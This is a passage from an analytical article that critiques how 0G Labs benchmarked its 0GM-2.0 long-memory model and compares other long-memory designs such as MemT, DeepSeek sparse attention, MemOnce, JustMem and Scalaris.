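0GM-2.0 also had a higher average score than Opus, Fable and Astra. It lost narrowly on TriviaQA, and it led Sonnet and Terra by the most on MuSiQue. The comparison did not include any Gemini model or OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Riley's article gives scores only for MuSiQue, and the only other tests it names are the three that 0GM-2.0 lost. All four are among the nine datasets that EverMind used for MSA. EverMind-AI's released model comes with data for eleven: those nine, a second version of TriviaQA, and what appears to be MS MARCO with 100 million tokens. 0G Labs probably took most or all of its ten tests from these eleven. If it did not use the 100-million-token set, the largest memory bank in its tests may have been TriviaQA's 10 million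 tokens, a twelfth of the 120 million it advertises.

A count of wins also leaves out the margins. *JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Beihang University, compared several memory systems on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The best system got 79.61% right and the next best 79.08%. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time (p = 0.532). In a table of wins, that gap would count as much as a 20-point lead. The average reflects margins, since a one-point lead on MuSiQue adds 0.1 points to an average over ten tests, but one test can have a large effect on it.

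0GM-2.0 beat the four smaller models in the comparison on every test, which is impressive if the comparison was fair. 0G Labs says three of the four are up to 15 times larger than 0GM-2.0, which would mean up to about 525 billion parameters. But EverMind's 4-billion-parameter model also had a higher average than RAG systems using a model almost 60 times its size. On these tests, how a system searches and the form of its answers can matter more than model size.

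### One search system for all the rivals

The nine rivals shared one retrieval setup, while 0GM-2.0 used its own memory. In this design, a search system typically picks a few passages for each question, and every rival answers from the same passages. This makes it fair to compare the rivals with each other, since if Opus beats Sonnet, the difference must come from the model.

0GM-2.0 differs from its rivals in both the model and the search. Suppose the rivals' shared search finds all the necessary passages for 70% of the questions, and one rival answers every one of those perfectly. If its other answers are on topic but wrong, the judge gives them a 1, and the rival averages 3.8 out of 5. Now suppose a weaker model has a memory that finds everything it needs for 90% of the questions, and it answers 95% of those correctly. Under the same scoring, it averages 4.42, which is higher than the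 rival's score even though the model is worse at using what it finds.

The quality of the shared search is therefore crucial, and Riley gives no details about it. EverMind's results show how much such details can matter. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B with different numbers of documents, with and without reranking:

| Documents given to Qwen3-235B | NarrativeQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
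|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without reranking | 1.413 | 2.646 | 1.988 |
| 10, without reranking | 2.427 | 3.582 | 2.647 |
| 1, with reranking | 3.212 | 1.855 | 1.801 |
| 10, with reranking | 3.375 | 3.583 | 2.605 |

The same model's NarrativeQA score ranges from 1.413 to 3.375 across the rows. A search system that returned only one document would also have lowered its MuSiQue score by more than half a point. If 0G Labs used a weak setup, all nine rivals were at the same disadvantage, so their number adds little to the evidence.

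The form of its answers may also have raised 0GM-2.0's scores. 0G Labs scored the tests out of 5, so it probably used EverMind's grading scale, which takes off a point for unnecessary content. A rival that answered every MuSiQue question correctly but always added a sentence of explanation would average 4, below 0GM-2.0's 4.48. 0G Labs presumably trained its model to answer in the expected form, as EverMind did.

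If 0G Labs' scores are comparable with EverMind's, this can't have hurt the rivals much on TriviaQA. MSA scored 4.621 there in EverMind's tests, 0GM-2.0 improved on MSA in every test, and the five strongest rivals scored higher still, so they can't have been losing a point on most of their answers. The effect is more likely on MS MARCO, where every RAG system in EverMind's tests scored around 3.

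0G Labs could separate the effects of model and memory by turning off CMSA and giving 0GM-2.0 the same search results as rival models. The drop in its score would show how much the memory method contributes. Any remaining lead would come from the model and its training.

### Reading everything, or searching again

The shared setup also kept the rivals from using the long context windows that 0G Labs compares its memory to. Three of EverMind's memory banks, those for DuReader, NarrativeQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, hold at most 722,000 tokens each. If 0G Labs kept those sizes, the strongest rivals could have read each of these banks in full. So could at least one smaller rival, GLM-5.3-Flash, which accepts 1 million tokens according to 机器之心's *千万token下，比DeepSeek式稀疏注意力再快22倍* (2026), a Chinese article on faster attention. The DuReader bank is barely larger than the context window of 0GM-2.0 itself.

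Four more banks, including the one for MuSiQue, held between 1.18 and 1.47 million tokens. A model with a 1-million-token window could have read each in two parts.

Cost is a reasonable objection, but all questions in a set use the same bank, so a provider can cache it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cached price, doubled for long requests, 722,000 tokens would cost about 58 cents per question, which is expensive for everyday use but affordable for a test of a few hundred questions.

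It's hard to predict how the rivals would have done. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, on two sets of questions about conversations, giving it either the full history or passages retrieved by plain RAG. On LongMemEval-S, where each history has about 112,000 tokens, the model got 77.16% right with the full history and 67.88% with RAG. On LoCoMo, where the conversations are much shorter, at about 17,000 tokens, it did worse with the full conversation (57.18%) than with RAG (63.82%). Newer models are much better at finding passages in long texts, so reading everything would probably help today's leading models more than it helped GPT-4.1-mini.

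The other models might also have done better with repeated searches, which MSA uses and 0GM-2.0 probably uses too. If the shared setup searched only once per question, they were at a clear disadvantage on multi-hop questions. This limit doesn't apply when customers use these models as agents, because an agent can search as often as it needs to.

Comparing 0GM-2.0 with a rival that searched repeatedly would not have required much new software, because software for this already existed under the Zero Gravity name. 0GMem, the add-on memory from 0G Foundation, has an optional planner in which a language model decides which of eight indexes to search. After the system runs the searches, the model checks whether the results are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it works out what went wrong and makes a new plan. Developers can also connect 0GMem to Claude Code.

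Repeated searching can also be simple. *SAG-Mem-1.0 Technical Report* (Wu, 2026) describes a system that runs an ordinary keyword search, picks out the useful passages, and uses words from them to guide a second search. The system scored 80.20 on LongMemEval, 7.20 points above the best system Wu compared it with. A system with this kind of search would have been a much stronger comparison for 0GM-2.0 on MuSiQue.

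### From 2.69 to 4.48 on MuSiQue

0GM-2.0 improved most over the original MSA on MuSiQue, which is the hardest of the ten tests, according to Riley. The average score rose from 2.69 to 4.48. If every answer were either correct and scored 5, or on topic but wrong and scored 1, the share of correct answers would have risen from 42% to 87%.

The largest gain came on MuSiQue. This is less surprising given that MSA scored far lower on MuSiQue than on any other set in EverMind's results, which left the most room for improvement. MSA already scored at least 3.395 out of 5 on each of the other eight sets, so a gain of 1.79 points was impossible on those.

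The gain is still large, but many things changed at once. The number of parameters rose almost ninefold, from 4 billion to 35 billion. If 0GM-2.0 has the same base as 0GM-1.0, that increase is in total parameters, not in those active for each token. The base would also belong to a newer generation of Qwen models. By default, 0GM-2.0 also reasons before it answers, whereas MSA's backbone answers directly. Reasoning first probably helps on MuSiQue, where a model has to work out one fact before it can look for the next.

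Chen and colleagues had attributed MSA's low MuSiQue score mainly to its small backbone. If they were right, a larger backbone should raise the score even with the same memory method. Their own results suggest that size would not account for the whole gain that 0G Labs reports. A much larger model raised the best RAG score on MuSiQue by only 0.55, less than a third of that gain. However, those RAG systems searched only once, and a larger model can't make up for documents that the search missed. A better model could add much more when combined with repeated searches.

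The known differences between CMSA and MSA are unlikely to have contributed much. Being able to add to the memory and choose when to search should matter little on MuSiQue, where the documents are available from the start and almost every question requires a search. CMSA may include other improvements that 0G Labs has not described, but on the available evidence, the larger and newer backbone, its reasoning and its training are more likely causes. Testing MSA with the 35-billion-parameter backbone, or CMSA with MSA's original backbone, would help settle this.

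Training on similar questions may be part of the explanation. EverMind's method of training MSA to run repeated searches requires questions whose supporting documents are known. MuSiQue is one of the few large sets that provide them, and it has a public training portion. If 0G Labs followed the same method, 0GM-2.0 may have practiced on thousands of questions of the same type. Such training is legitimate, but the gain would then be a poor guide to how well the model connects facts in a customer's own messages. Such practice might also explain why the score is oddly high for the hardest of ten tests. In EverMind's tests, MSA scored above 4.48 only on TriviaQA.

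Rival companies may also have trained their models on some of this material, deliberately or not, because most of these question sets are several years old and easy to find online.

### A baseline that differs from the published score

Chen and colleagues published a MuSiQue score of 2.211 for MSA, not 2.69, and EverMind-AI still lists 2.211 on the released model's page. 0G Labs has not publicly explained the difference. It can't have copied the wrong number from EverMind's results, because none of the RAG systems there scored above 2.647 on MuSiQue.

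The two baselines most likely differ because 0G Labs reran the released model with a different LLM judge. EverMind provides the scripts for this, and a slightly more lenient judge would raise the score. If 70% of the answers are wrong, for example, giving two thirds of them a 2 instead of a 1 raises the average by 0.47, almost exactly the difference between the baselines.

A smaller memory bank could have had the same effect, since the router would have had fewer irrelevant documents to filter out. The baseline could also be a retrained version with 4 billion parameters rather than EverMind's own model. *MSA × Qwen3.5* is one such version, though its page gives no scores.

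The higher baseline makes the gain look smaller (1.79 points, rather than 2.27 measured from 2.211), so 0G Labs doesn't seem to have chosen it to make the new model look better. If the same judge graded both models on the same memory bank, 1.79 is the fairer figure. But 0GM-2.0's score of 4.48 can't be compared directly with EverMind's published scores for RAG systems, which might also have been about half a point higher under 0G Labs' conditions.

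### Did the rivals already know the answers?

0GM-2.0 scored lower than Opus, Fable and Astra on NarrativeQA and PopQA. Riley says these tests favor knowledge memorized in training. By Riley's account, the other models sometimes answered from memory when the search failed, and 0GM-2.0 has fewer parameters in which to store such knowledge.

One part of the pattern supports this. 0GM-2.0 beat Sonnet and Terra on both tests. All the rivals had the same search system, so the difference between Opus and Sonnet must come from the models themselves. Opus, Fable and Astra are their developers' stronger models and presumably know more facts. But they are probably also better at interpreting difficult passages, which would produce the same pattern.

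The explanation fits PopQA less well than it might seem. PopQA was designed to compare what models remember with what they can look up, and it includes many obscure subjects that models are unlikely to remember. *MIRAGE*, a benchmark for retrieval systems, includes a typical PopQA question: "What is John Mayne's occupation?" The expected answer, "journalist", comes from a Wikipedia page. A system that finds the page should have little trouble, but few models are likely to know the answer without it.

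EverMind's results also suggest that a larger model has little advantage on PopQA. With one document and no reranking, RAG with Qwen3-235B scored 2.810, slightly below the 2.959 of RAG with the 4-billion-parameter backbone. The two models' best scores across all setups were less than 0.1 apart. If memorized knowledge made a large difference, the larger model should have been well ahead. But Opus, Fable and Astra may know far more than Qwen3-235B, so this doesn't rule out memorized knowledge as an explanation.

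Memorized knowledge could well help on NarrativeQA, because people wrote its questions from Wikipedia plot summaries, and a model that has read those summaries may know the answers without the stories. But this was also the only dataset on which the original MSA lost to a RAG system with the same backbone. The two systems started with the same memorized knowledge, so the gap must come mostly from the search or from MSA's additional training.

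The search is a likely cause. Reranking lowered Qwen3-235B's scores on the two multi-hop sets, but with a single document it raised the model's NarrativeQA score from 1.413 to 3.212. The right passage there is apparently often among the first 100 search results but seldom at the top, probably because passages from the same story contain the same characters and places. MSA's router has to tell such passages apart using compressed keys, without a separate reranker. If the shared setup used reranking, it may have found the right passages more often than 0GM-2.0 did.

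Memorized knowledge better explains the results on TriviaQA, which Riley calls a straightforward trivia lookup. Quiz questions are often about well-known facts, and in EverMind's tests the larger models raised the best RAG score by 0.31. TriviaQA was also the only test where 0GM-2.0 trailed all five of the stronger rivals.

0G Labs could easily check the explanation by asking each rival the same questions without any documents. If Opus still got most of the PopQA answers right, its win would be due to memory. If it got few right, the shared search must have supplied the answers, and 0GM-2.0 would have lost to ordinary retrieval.

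### No known test of conversation

0G Labs designed CMSA for conversations, but none of the four tests Riley names involves one. The other six don't either, if they also come from EverMind's list. In every set on that list, the collection is complete before the first question, and the answer doesn't change as more text comes in.

In conversation, people correct themselves, change their minds and refer to things indirectly. LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure how well a system handles this.

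LoCoMo consists of questions about ten long conversations, each spread over many sessions. Some are about a single fact, while others depend on when something happened or on details from several sessions. Of the 1,986 questions, 446 are adversarial, which means they are designed to mislead the system, for example by asking about something nobody said. Chen, Wang and colleagues left out the adversarial questions because those have no reference answers for a judge to compare responses with.

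LongMemEval focuses on chats between a user and an assistant. The 500 questions in its S version cover several abilities, including:

- **Knowledge updates.** If the user said in June that Heron was on rack B4 and in September that it had moved to C2, the right answer is C2.
- **Timing.** The system may have to work out which of two events came first, or how long ago something happened.
- **Preferences.** A user who once mentioned being a vegetarian should not get a recipe with chicken.
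- **The assistant's own statements.** The user may ask for the third item on a list that the assistant wrote weeks earlier.

Testing knowledge updates would be especially informative for 0GM-2.0, because the original MSA discards the order of its documents. None of the four named tests would reveal a weakness in handling such updates.

Neither Riley's article nor 0G's catalogue gives a score for 0GM-2.0 on either test. JustMem, the memory system from Chen, Wang and colleagues, scored 83.40% on LongMemEval-S, even though it used GPT-4.1-mini to answer the questions. Plain RAG with the same model scored 67.88%, so the memory method made a large difference.

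Running LoCoMo would have been easy for 0G Labs, because the code for 0GMem includes a script for it. 0G Foundation used this script to get its reported score of 88.67% for 0GMem. Without the adversarial questions, the score is 86.7%, on the same number of questions that the JustMem study used. This score still isn't directly comparable with the JustMem study's result, because 0GMem uses a stronger model by default.

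0GMem's score also depends on which questions its developer includes. The 96% accuracy advertised in the project's short description comes from only three of the ten conversations. On the other seven, 0GMem answered 1,176 of 1,381 questions correctly, or 85%.

A high score on these tests would not show that a 120-million-token memory works. A LoCoMo conversation or a LongMemEval-S history fits easily into 0GM-2.0's context window, so the model could answer without using its memory bank. A more demanding test could load all 500 LongMemEval-S histories, about 56 million tokens, into one account. Because the 500 users have different jobs, diets and travel plans, each question would have to specify which user it is about. Much like a large company's history, the memory would contain hundreds of plausible but wrong answers to many of the questions.

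## Other ways to give a model a long memory

0GM-2.0 keeps a compressed copy of the history and searches it when a question requires it. Other developers have enlarged the context window, condensed the history into a fixed-size set of numbers, moved the full KV cache to cheaper storage, or kept notes in ordinary text.

### Earlier models with very long windows

In August 2024, Magic AI announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a context window of 100 million tokens, close to 0GM-2.0's 120 million. It was a small prototype, and the company conceded that it was not yet good at writing code. The main evidence for its long context was HashHop, a test Magic designed. The model receives many pairs of random strings, such as "k7 = p2" and "p2 = x9", and has to follow the chain from k7 to x9. It can't guess the answer because the strings are random, and following the chain resembles answering a multi-hop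 question. But the test doesn't show whether a model can use 100 million tokens of ordinary text or code. Magic said it was training a larger version, but it does not appear to have released either model to the public.

Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025 for anyone to download, had a stated window of 10 million tokens. Meta trained it on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the way the model handled token positions for it to work at about 40 times that length. The full window needed far more GPU memory than most hosting services would give one customer, so they generally offered a small fraction of it.

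In 2024, Google also reported research tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro at up to 10 million tokens and offered customers a 2-million-token window, but the window of Gemini 4 Argon is back to about 1 million. Accepting a very long input turned out to be easier than using it well at a reasonable price. 0GM-2.0 avoids part of this problem by searching its memory instead of reading all of it.

### A memory of fixed size inside the model

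MemT 1.0, from the Chinese company MemTensor, gives each conversation its own memory state, a set of tables of numbers that stays the same size however long the conversation gets. Once the model has absorbed the history into this state, it discards the history. MemTensor released two versions in October 2026, Nano with 36 billion parameters and Flash with 288 billion. In November it added Pro, with 554 billion, which it developed with Nvidia.

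After each turn, the model updates the state token by token, and trained gates control what it writes, erases and forgets. 杨 (2026), in *记忆张量联合英伟达推出 MemT‑1.0‑Pro 记忆原生大模型，已在 Hugging Face 开源*, names the update mechanism as GDN-2. Its name points to Gated DeltaNet (GDN), whose basic rule Nie, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemOnce*, give as

$$S_i = \alpha_i S_{i-1} + \beta_i\,(v_i - \alpha_i S_{i-1}k_i)\,k_i^{\top}$$

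$S$ is the table, and multiplying it by a key $k$ returns the value stored under that key. The gate $\alpha$ controls how much of the old table the model keeps, and $\beta$ controls how strongly it writes. The part in brackets is the difference between the new value $v$ and the value the table currently returns, so the rule writes only the correction.

Suppose the table returns 4 for the key "Heron's rack", and a new message gives the value as 7. With both gates at 1 and a key of length 1, the rule adds the missing 3, and the table then returns 7. This erases the old value, as a user would want when a fact changes. But if another key has a similarity of 0.6 to this one, its stored value also shifts by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A table with 128 columns can hold only 128 keys at right angles to each other, so any entries beyond that must change old ones.

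The model can learn to use this limited space well. ifanr's *押注记忆原生，MemT 1.0 破局养成系 AI 下半场* (2026) describes a test in which a user gives the date of an exhibition, later moves it to Sunday, and also mentions a Monday option that nobody adopts. More than 500 turns of unrelated chat follow, totalling about 66,000 tokens. Without access to the text, MemT gave both the original and the new date and did not mistake the Monday option for the decision. The original MSA could get such a correction wrong because it discards the order of documents. This is only a single example, however.

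On 11 memory tests, Flash averaged 50.6 and Nano 47.0, while the best earlier method that also keeps its memory inside the model averaged 38.1. The results were about level with those of retrieval systems, according to 杨 (2026), in *记忆张量MemT 1.0发布并开源，长历史推理提速最高近4倍*. Without the second training stage, in which a stronger model guided what MemT retrieved from memory, Nano's average fell to 36.3.

For a history of 256,000 tokens, the state takes up about 40 MiB, compared with 5.06 GiB for a full KV cache. MemT begins its answer after about 0.1 seconds at any length tested, while the same history in an ordinary context window takes about 0.45 seconds. An application can also save the state as a file and load it when the user returns. A 40 MiB file is far smaller than the 207 GB that a full 120-million-token memory would need in the illustration based on EverMind's model.

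At 256,000 tokens, the state has about 160 bytes per token of history, far more than the roughly four bytes of text in a token. Any details lost at that length are therefore due to how the model writes and reads the state, not to a lack of space. At 120 million tokens, the same state would have only a third of a byte per token, less than a tenth of the size of the text, so no training could make it reproduce the whole history word for word.

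MemTensor acknowledges that some systems that search stored text still do better on very long histories when a question needs a lot of fine-grained evidence, according to 杨's November article. The histories in BEAM-1M, one of the 11 tests, average 1.04 million tokens and reach 1.52 million, according to *HoMe* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI assistants. Flash scored 37.04 on it and Pro scored 41.80, according to Faisal's *MemTensor and Nvidia Open-Source MemT-1.0-Pro, a 554B Model That Remembers* (2026). Faisal also describes Pro's state as holding 13 million tokens, but 13 million is more likely the count of numbers in the state, as 杨's article suggests.

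For general lessons, exact wording matters less. MemTensor stored advice from earlier programming tasks in Nano's memory and ran the model three times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Its average success rate rose from 66.07% to 69.33%, about the same as the 68.87% it reached when given the same kind of advice as text in its context window.

The contents of such a memory are harder to inspect or delete. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, describes memory inside a model as often less transparent and harder to edit safely than external memory. If a user tells MemT that Heron has moved, the model may overwrite the old rack number, but there is no separate entry a developer could open to check. To be sure of removing one message, the developer would have to rebuild the state from a history without it, which is possible only if the text of that history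 still exists.

### Keeping the whole cache, but not on the GPU

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite approach to MemT. Its sparse attention, introduced with the V3.2 models in 2025, keeps the keys and values of every token and chooses which ones to read each time the model produces a new token. A small component called the lightning indexer scores each earlier token $s$ for the token at position $t$:

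$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\max\!\big(0,\ q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_s\big)$$

The indexer has its own small queries $q^I$ and keys $k^I$, which take less computation to compare than the ones in ordinary attention. The weights $w$ determine how much each indexer head $j$ counts. The model then attends fully to the highest-scoring tokens, 2,048 of them in DeepSeek-V3.2.

DeepSeek's selection is more precise than MSA's search. A rack number that appears once has its own key, while MSA averages it with up to 63 neighbors. DeepSeek's model can also change its selection in the middle of a sentence. It keeps the original order of the text, so it can detect that a correction came later.

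The disadvantage is that computation and storage both grow with the history. For a 500-token answer about a million tokens of text, the indexer has to compute about 500 million scores in each layer. Each score takes little compute, but 120 million tokens of text would require 60 billion of them. The full cache also has to stay available.

Much of the work in 2026 has gone into moving that cache off the GPU. HiSparse, from LMSYS, keeps the full cache in the computer's ordinary memory and only a small buffer of recently used entries on the GPU. When the indexer selects a token that is missing from the buffer, the system copies its entry to the GPU and discards the least recently used one. This works because neighboring tokens of an answer tend to need many of the same entries. Doubling the buffer from 2,048 to 4,096 entries substantially reduced how often selected tokens were missing from it.

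HiSparse mainly helps one machine serve more people. With 256 simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each, GLM-5.1 produced more than three times as much text per second with HiSparse as without it. In some tests with longer inputs, the gain was up to fivefold. With only a few requests, HiSparse made the model slightly slower, because the GPU had spare memory and the copying took time.

*FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that predicts which parts of the cache the model will need next and keeps only those on the GPU. On average, this left 13.5% of the usual cache there, and less than 10% at 500,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points. The developers trained the predictor like an ordinary search model, without loading the language model. This weakens EverMind's argument that a search works much better when it learns together with the model, because a separately trained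 search can apparently choose well enough to lose no accuracy, at least up to 500,000 tokens.

None of this makes the cache much smaller. For MSA's backbone, an ordinary cache of 120 million tokens would take about 17.7 terabytes. DeepSeek's models use a more compact format, but a cache of that length would still be too large for a typical server's memory. NVIDIA sells CMX, a storage system that lets many GPUs share KV caches held outside their own memory. A provider could use storage like this for much longer histories, but it would have to pay for terabytes per customer.

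A user can add a correction just by writing it, since the model's input shows that it came last. Deleting a message would take a lot of computation, because the system would have to recompute everything after it.

### MemOnce, the closest relative of MSA

Like MSA, MemOnce, which Nie and colleagues published in November 2026, compresses the history, keeps it outside the GPU and searches it for each new input. The two methods differ in how much detail they keep and how often they search.

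The model processes the history in segments and saves the hidden states from its last layer only. From each segment it keeps the final eighth. A segment of 640 tokens leaves 80 states, which can contain information from the whole segment because each token can draw on the ones before it. When the model needs a segment again, small trained networks turn the saved states $M$ back into keys and values for each attention layer $l$:

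$$K^l = K^l_{\text{Proj}}(M), \qquad V^l = V^l_{\text{Proj}}(M)$$

MSA would store only 10 averages for the same 640 tokens, but it has to store a separate set for each of 18 layers. MemOnce therefore keeps eight times as many positions in less space. In a model like MSA's backbone, where a hidden state has 2,560 numbers, MemOnce's saved states for 120 million tokens would take about 77 GB at 2 bytes per number, compared with 207 GB for MSA.

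MemOnce searches once per input, whereas MSA searches separately in each layer. It selects 64 chunks and uses them in every layer, together with the most recent part of the history. Finding and loading the chunks takes 64.2 milliseconds. MemOnce uses about 25 MB of GPU memory at every length up to 1 million tokens, while an ordinary cache grows to more than 32 GB.

Nie and colleagues added the method to two small Qwen3.5 models and compared them with the unmodified versions, which read the full history:

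| Test (average history) | 2B, full history | 2B, MemOnce | 4B, full history | 4B, MemOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemBench (4,000 tokens) | 72.69 | 73.54 | 82.64 | 84.34 |
| LoCoMo (21,000) | 64.35 | 59.03 | 69.55 | 67.01 |
| LongMemEval (115,000) | 41.00 | 35.40 | 42.20 | 47.40 |
| PersonaMem-128 (128,000) | 45.00 | 48.50 | 43.50 | 53.60 |
| PersonaMem-1M (1 million) | 23.60 | 39.40 | 33.60 | 48.00 |
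| Average | 49.33 | 51.17 | 54.30 | 60.07 |

The gains are largest at 1 million tokens, where the unmodified models do badly. On LoCoMo, reading everything was better at both sizes. The results therefore don't show that MemOnce would beat a leading model, which can use a million tokens much better than these small models.

MemOnce is interesting for 0GM-2.0 mainly because it answers from compressed memory without loading the original text. MSA did much worse without that text, but MemOnce did better on average than a model that read all of it. Compressed memory can apparently supply answers as well as locate text, if it keeps enough detail and the model learns to answer from it. Keeping the original text is still useful for exact quotations.

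Nie and colleagues didn't include MSA in their main comparison, so it is unclear which method is better. They also leave long coding tasks and tool use for later work. Their 4-billion-parameter model took 41 seconds to encode 1 million tokens. If the time kept growing in proportion to length, 120 million tokens would take about 83 minutes, though a system would have to encode each history only once.

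### Notes and messages kept as text

The simplest way to give a model a long memory is to store the memory outside the model as ordinary text, as JustMem and Scalaris do. Their developers can inspect and edit every entry, and can replace the language model without rebuilding the memory.

In JustMem, a language model turns each session into short "cards". Each card holds one fact, event or preference, a link to the original conversation, and a date if there is one. A card averages about 19 tokens. A typical LongMemEval-S history of 112,000 tokens becomes about 395 cards, or 7,500 tokens in total.

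For each question, a planning step chooses one of three ways to read the cards. For a single fact, the system runs one search and returns ten cards. For evidence scattered over several sessions, it also searches with up to two rewritten versions of the question, but returns only ten cards in total. This raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts from 65.96% to 78.72%. For exact details, such as a plan or a piece of code, it follows the link and loads the original conversation.

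The last option was essential for questions about what the assistant had written. With the cards alone, JustMem answered only 18 of 56 correctly, because it makes the cards from the user's messages and leaves out the assistant's. With the original conversation, it answered 53 correctly, and in the other three cases it had failed to find the right conversation. But loading the original for every question lowered overall accuracy, because the extra text interfered with answering. Like MSA, JustMem works best when it uses its compact index to find the original text.

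Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested JustMem on LoCoMo-Plus, which poses a problem that CMSA is likely to face. An earlier remark should affect the answer even though it has little in common with the new request, as with the old instruction about restarting the billing database. Searching for similar words or meanings is therefore not enough. JustMem did best, with 62.59% right, compared with 31.67% for the next best system and 21.70% for a model given the full conversation.

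*Scalaris* (Gandhi, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system from the Indian firm Motilal Oswal Financial Services that turns the user's messages into a graph of facts and connections and divides the assistant's answers into short, separately searchable pieces. The system answered 92.2% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly, compared with 76.2% when it used graphs for both sides of the conversation and 86.3% when it used separate pieces for both.

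The graph handles corrections especially well. It stores when each fact was true and when the system received it. If someone writes in September that Heron is on rack C2, the system marks "Heron is on rack B4" as no longer true from that point but keeps the entry. It can then answer both where Heron is now and where it was in July. Scalaris scored 89.74% on LongMemEval-S questions about updated facts.

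Scalaris scored 90.77% on LoCoMo without the adversarial questions. Hindsight, another system, has higher published scores on both tests (94.6% and 92.0%), but it gives the model about ten times as much text per question. JustMem's lower scores (83.40% and 79.61%) aren't directly comparable, because it used GPT-4.1-mini to write its answers, while Scalaris used the stronger GPT-4o.

Text memories can also be cheap to use. JustMem needs about 1,700 tokens per LongMemEval-S question, and Scalaris retrieves about 4,100. At GPT-6.2 Astra's input price, 4,100 tokens cost about 3 cents, compared with 90 cents for a full history of 112,000 tokens. But if OpenAI still has the history cached from a recent question, reading all of it costs only about 4.5 cents. For conversations of this length, text memories therefore save the most money when the user comes back after a break.

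Longer histories are harder to handle. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) compares memory systems on LongMemEval-S and LongMemEval-M, whose histories have about 1.5 million tokens. Three of the systems, including HippoRAG 2, ran out of time on the M version. Another, SeCom, finished, but its score fell from 56.00 to 42.80. The score of a model given as much of the history as fits in 128,000 tokens fell from 50.60 to 12.20. Published results for JustMem and Scalaris cover only histories of up to about 115,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of the length 0G Labs advertises for 0GM-2.0.

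### The designs side by side

The table uses MSA's published details where 0G Labs has given none for 0GM-2.0. The resources used per question are in different units because the developers measured different things.

| Design | Capacity | Cost per question | Correcting a stored fact | Longest history tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0GM-2.0 and MSA | 120 million tokens per account in 0GM-2.0 | A pass through the whole index in each round, plus the text it loads | Replacing a document is simple, but MSA does not mark older statements as outdated | 100 million tokens for MSA, with single-fact questions; unpublished for 0GM-2.0 |
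| MemT 1.0 | No set length, but the whole history shares a fixed state (about 40 MiB) | About 0.1 seconds to the first token at any length tested | The model can overwrite it, but a developer can't inspect or delete a single entry | About 1 million tokens |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention, with most of the cache off the GPU | The model's context window and the storage available for the cache | A cheap score for every earlier token, then full attention to 2,048 in V3.2 | Adding a correction is easy; deleting the old text means recomputing what follows | 500,000 tokens, in FlashMemory |
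| MemOnce | Grows with the available storage | One search of about 0.06 seconds, then attention to 64 chunks and recent history | Probably by replacing a segment; untested | About 1 million tokens |
| JustMem | Grows with the available storage | About 1,700 tokens | Dates show which card is newer, and a developer can edit cards | About 112,000 tokens |
| Scalaris | Grows with the available storage | About 4,100 tokens and a search of about one second | The system ends the old fact's validity and keeps it as history | About 115,000 tokens |
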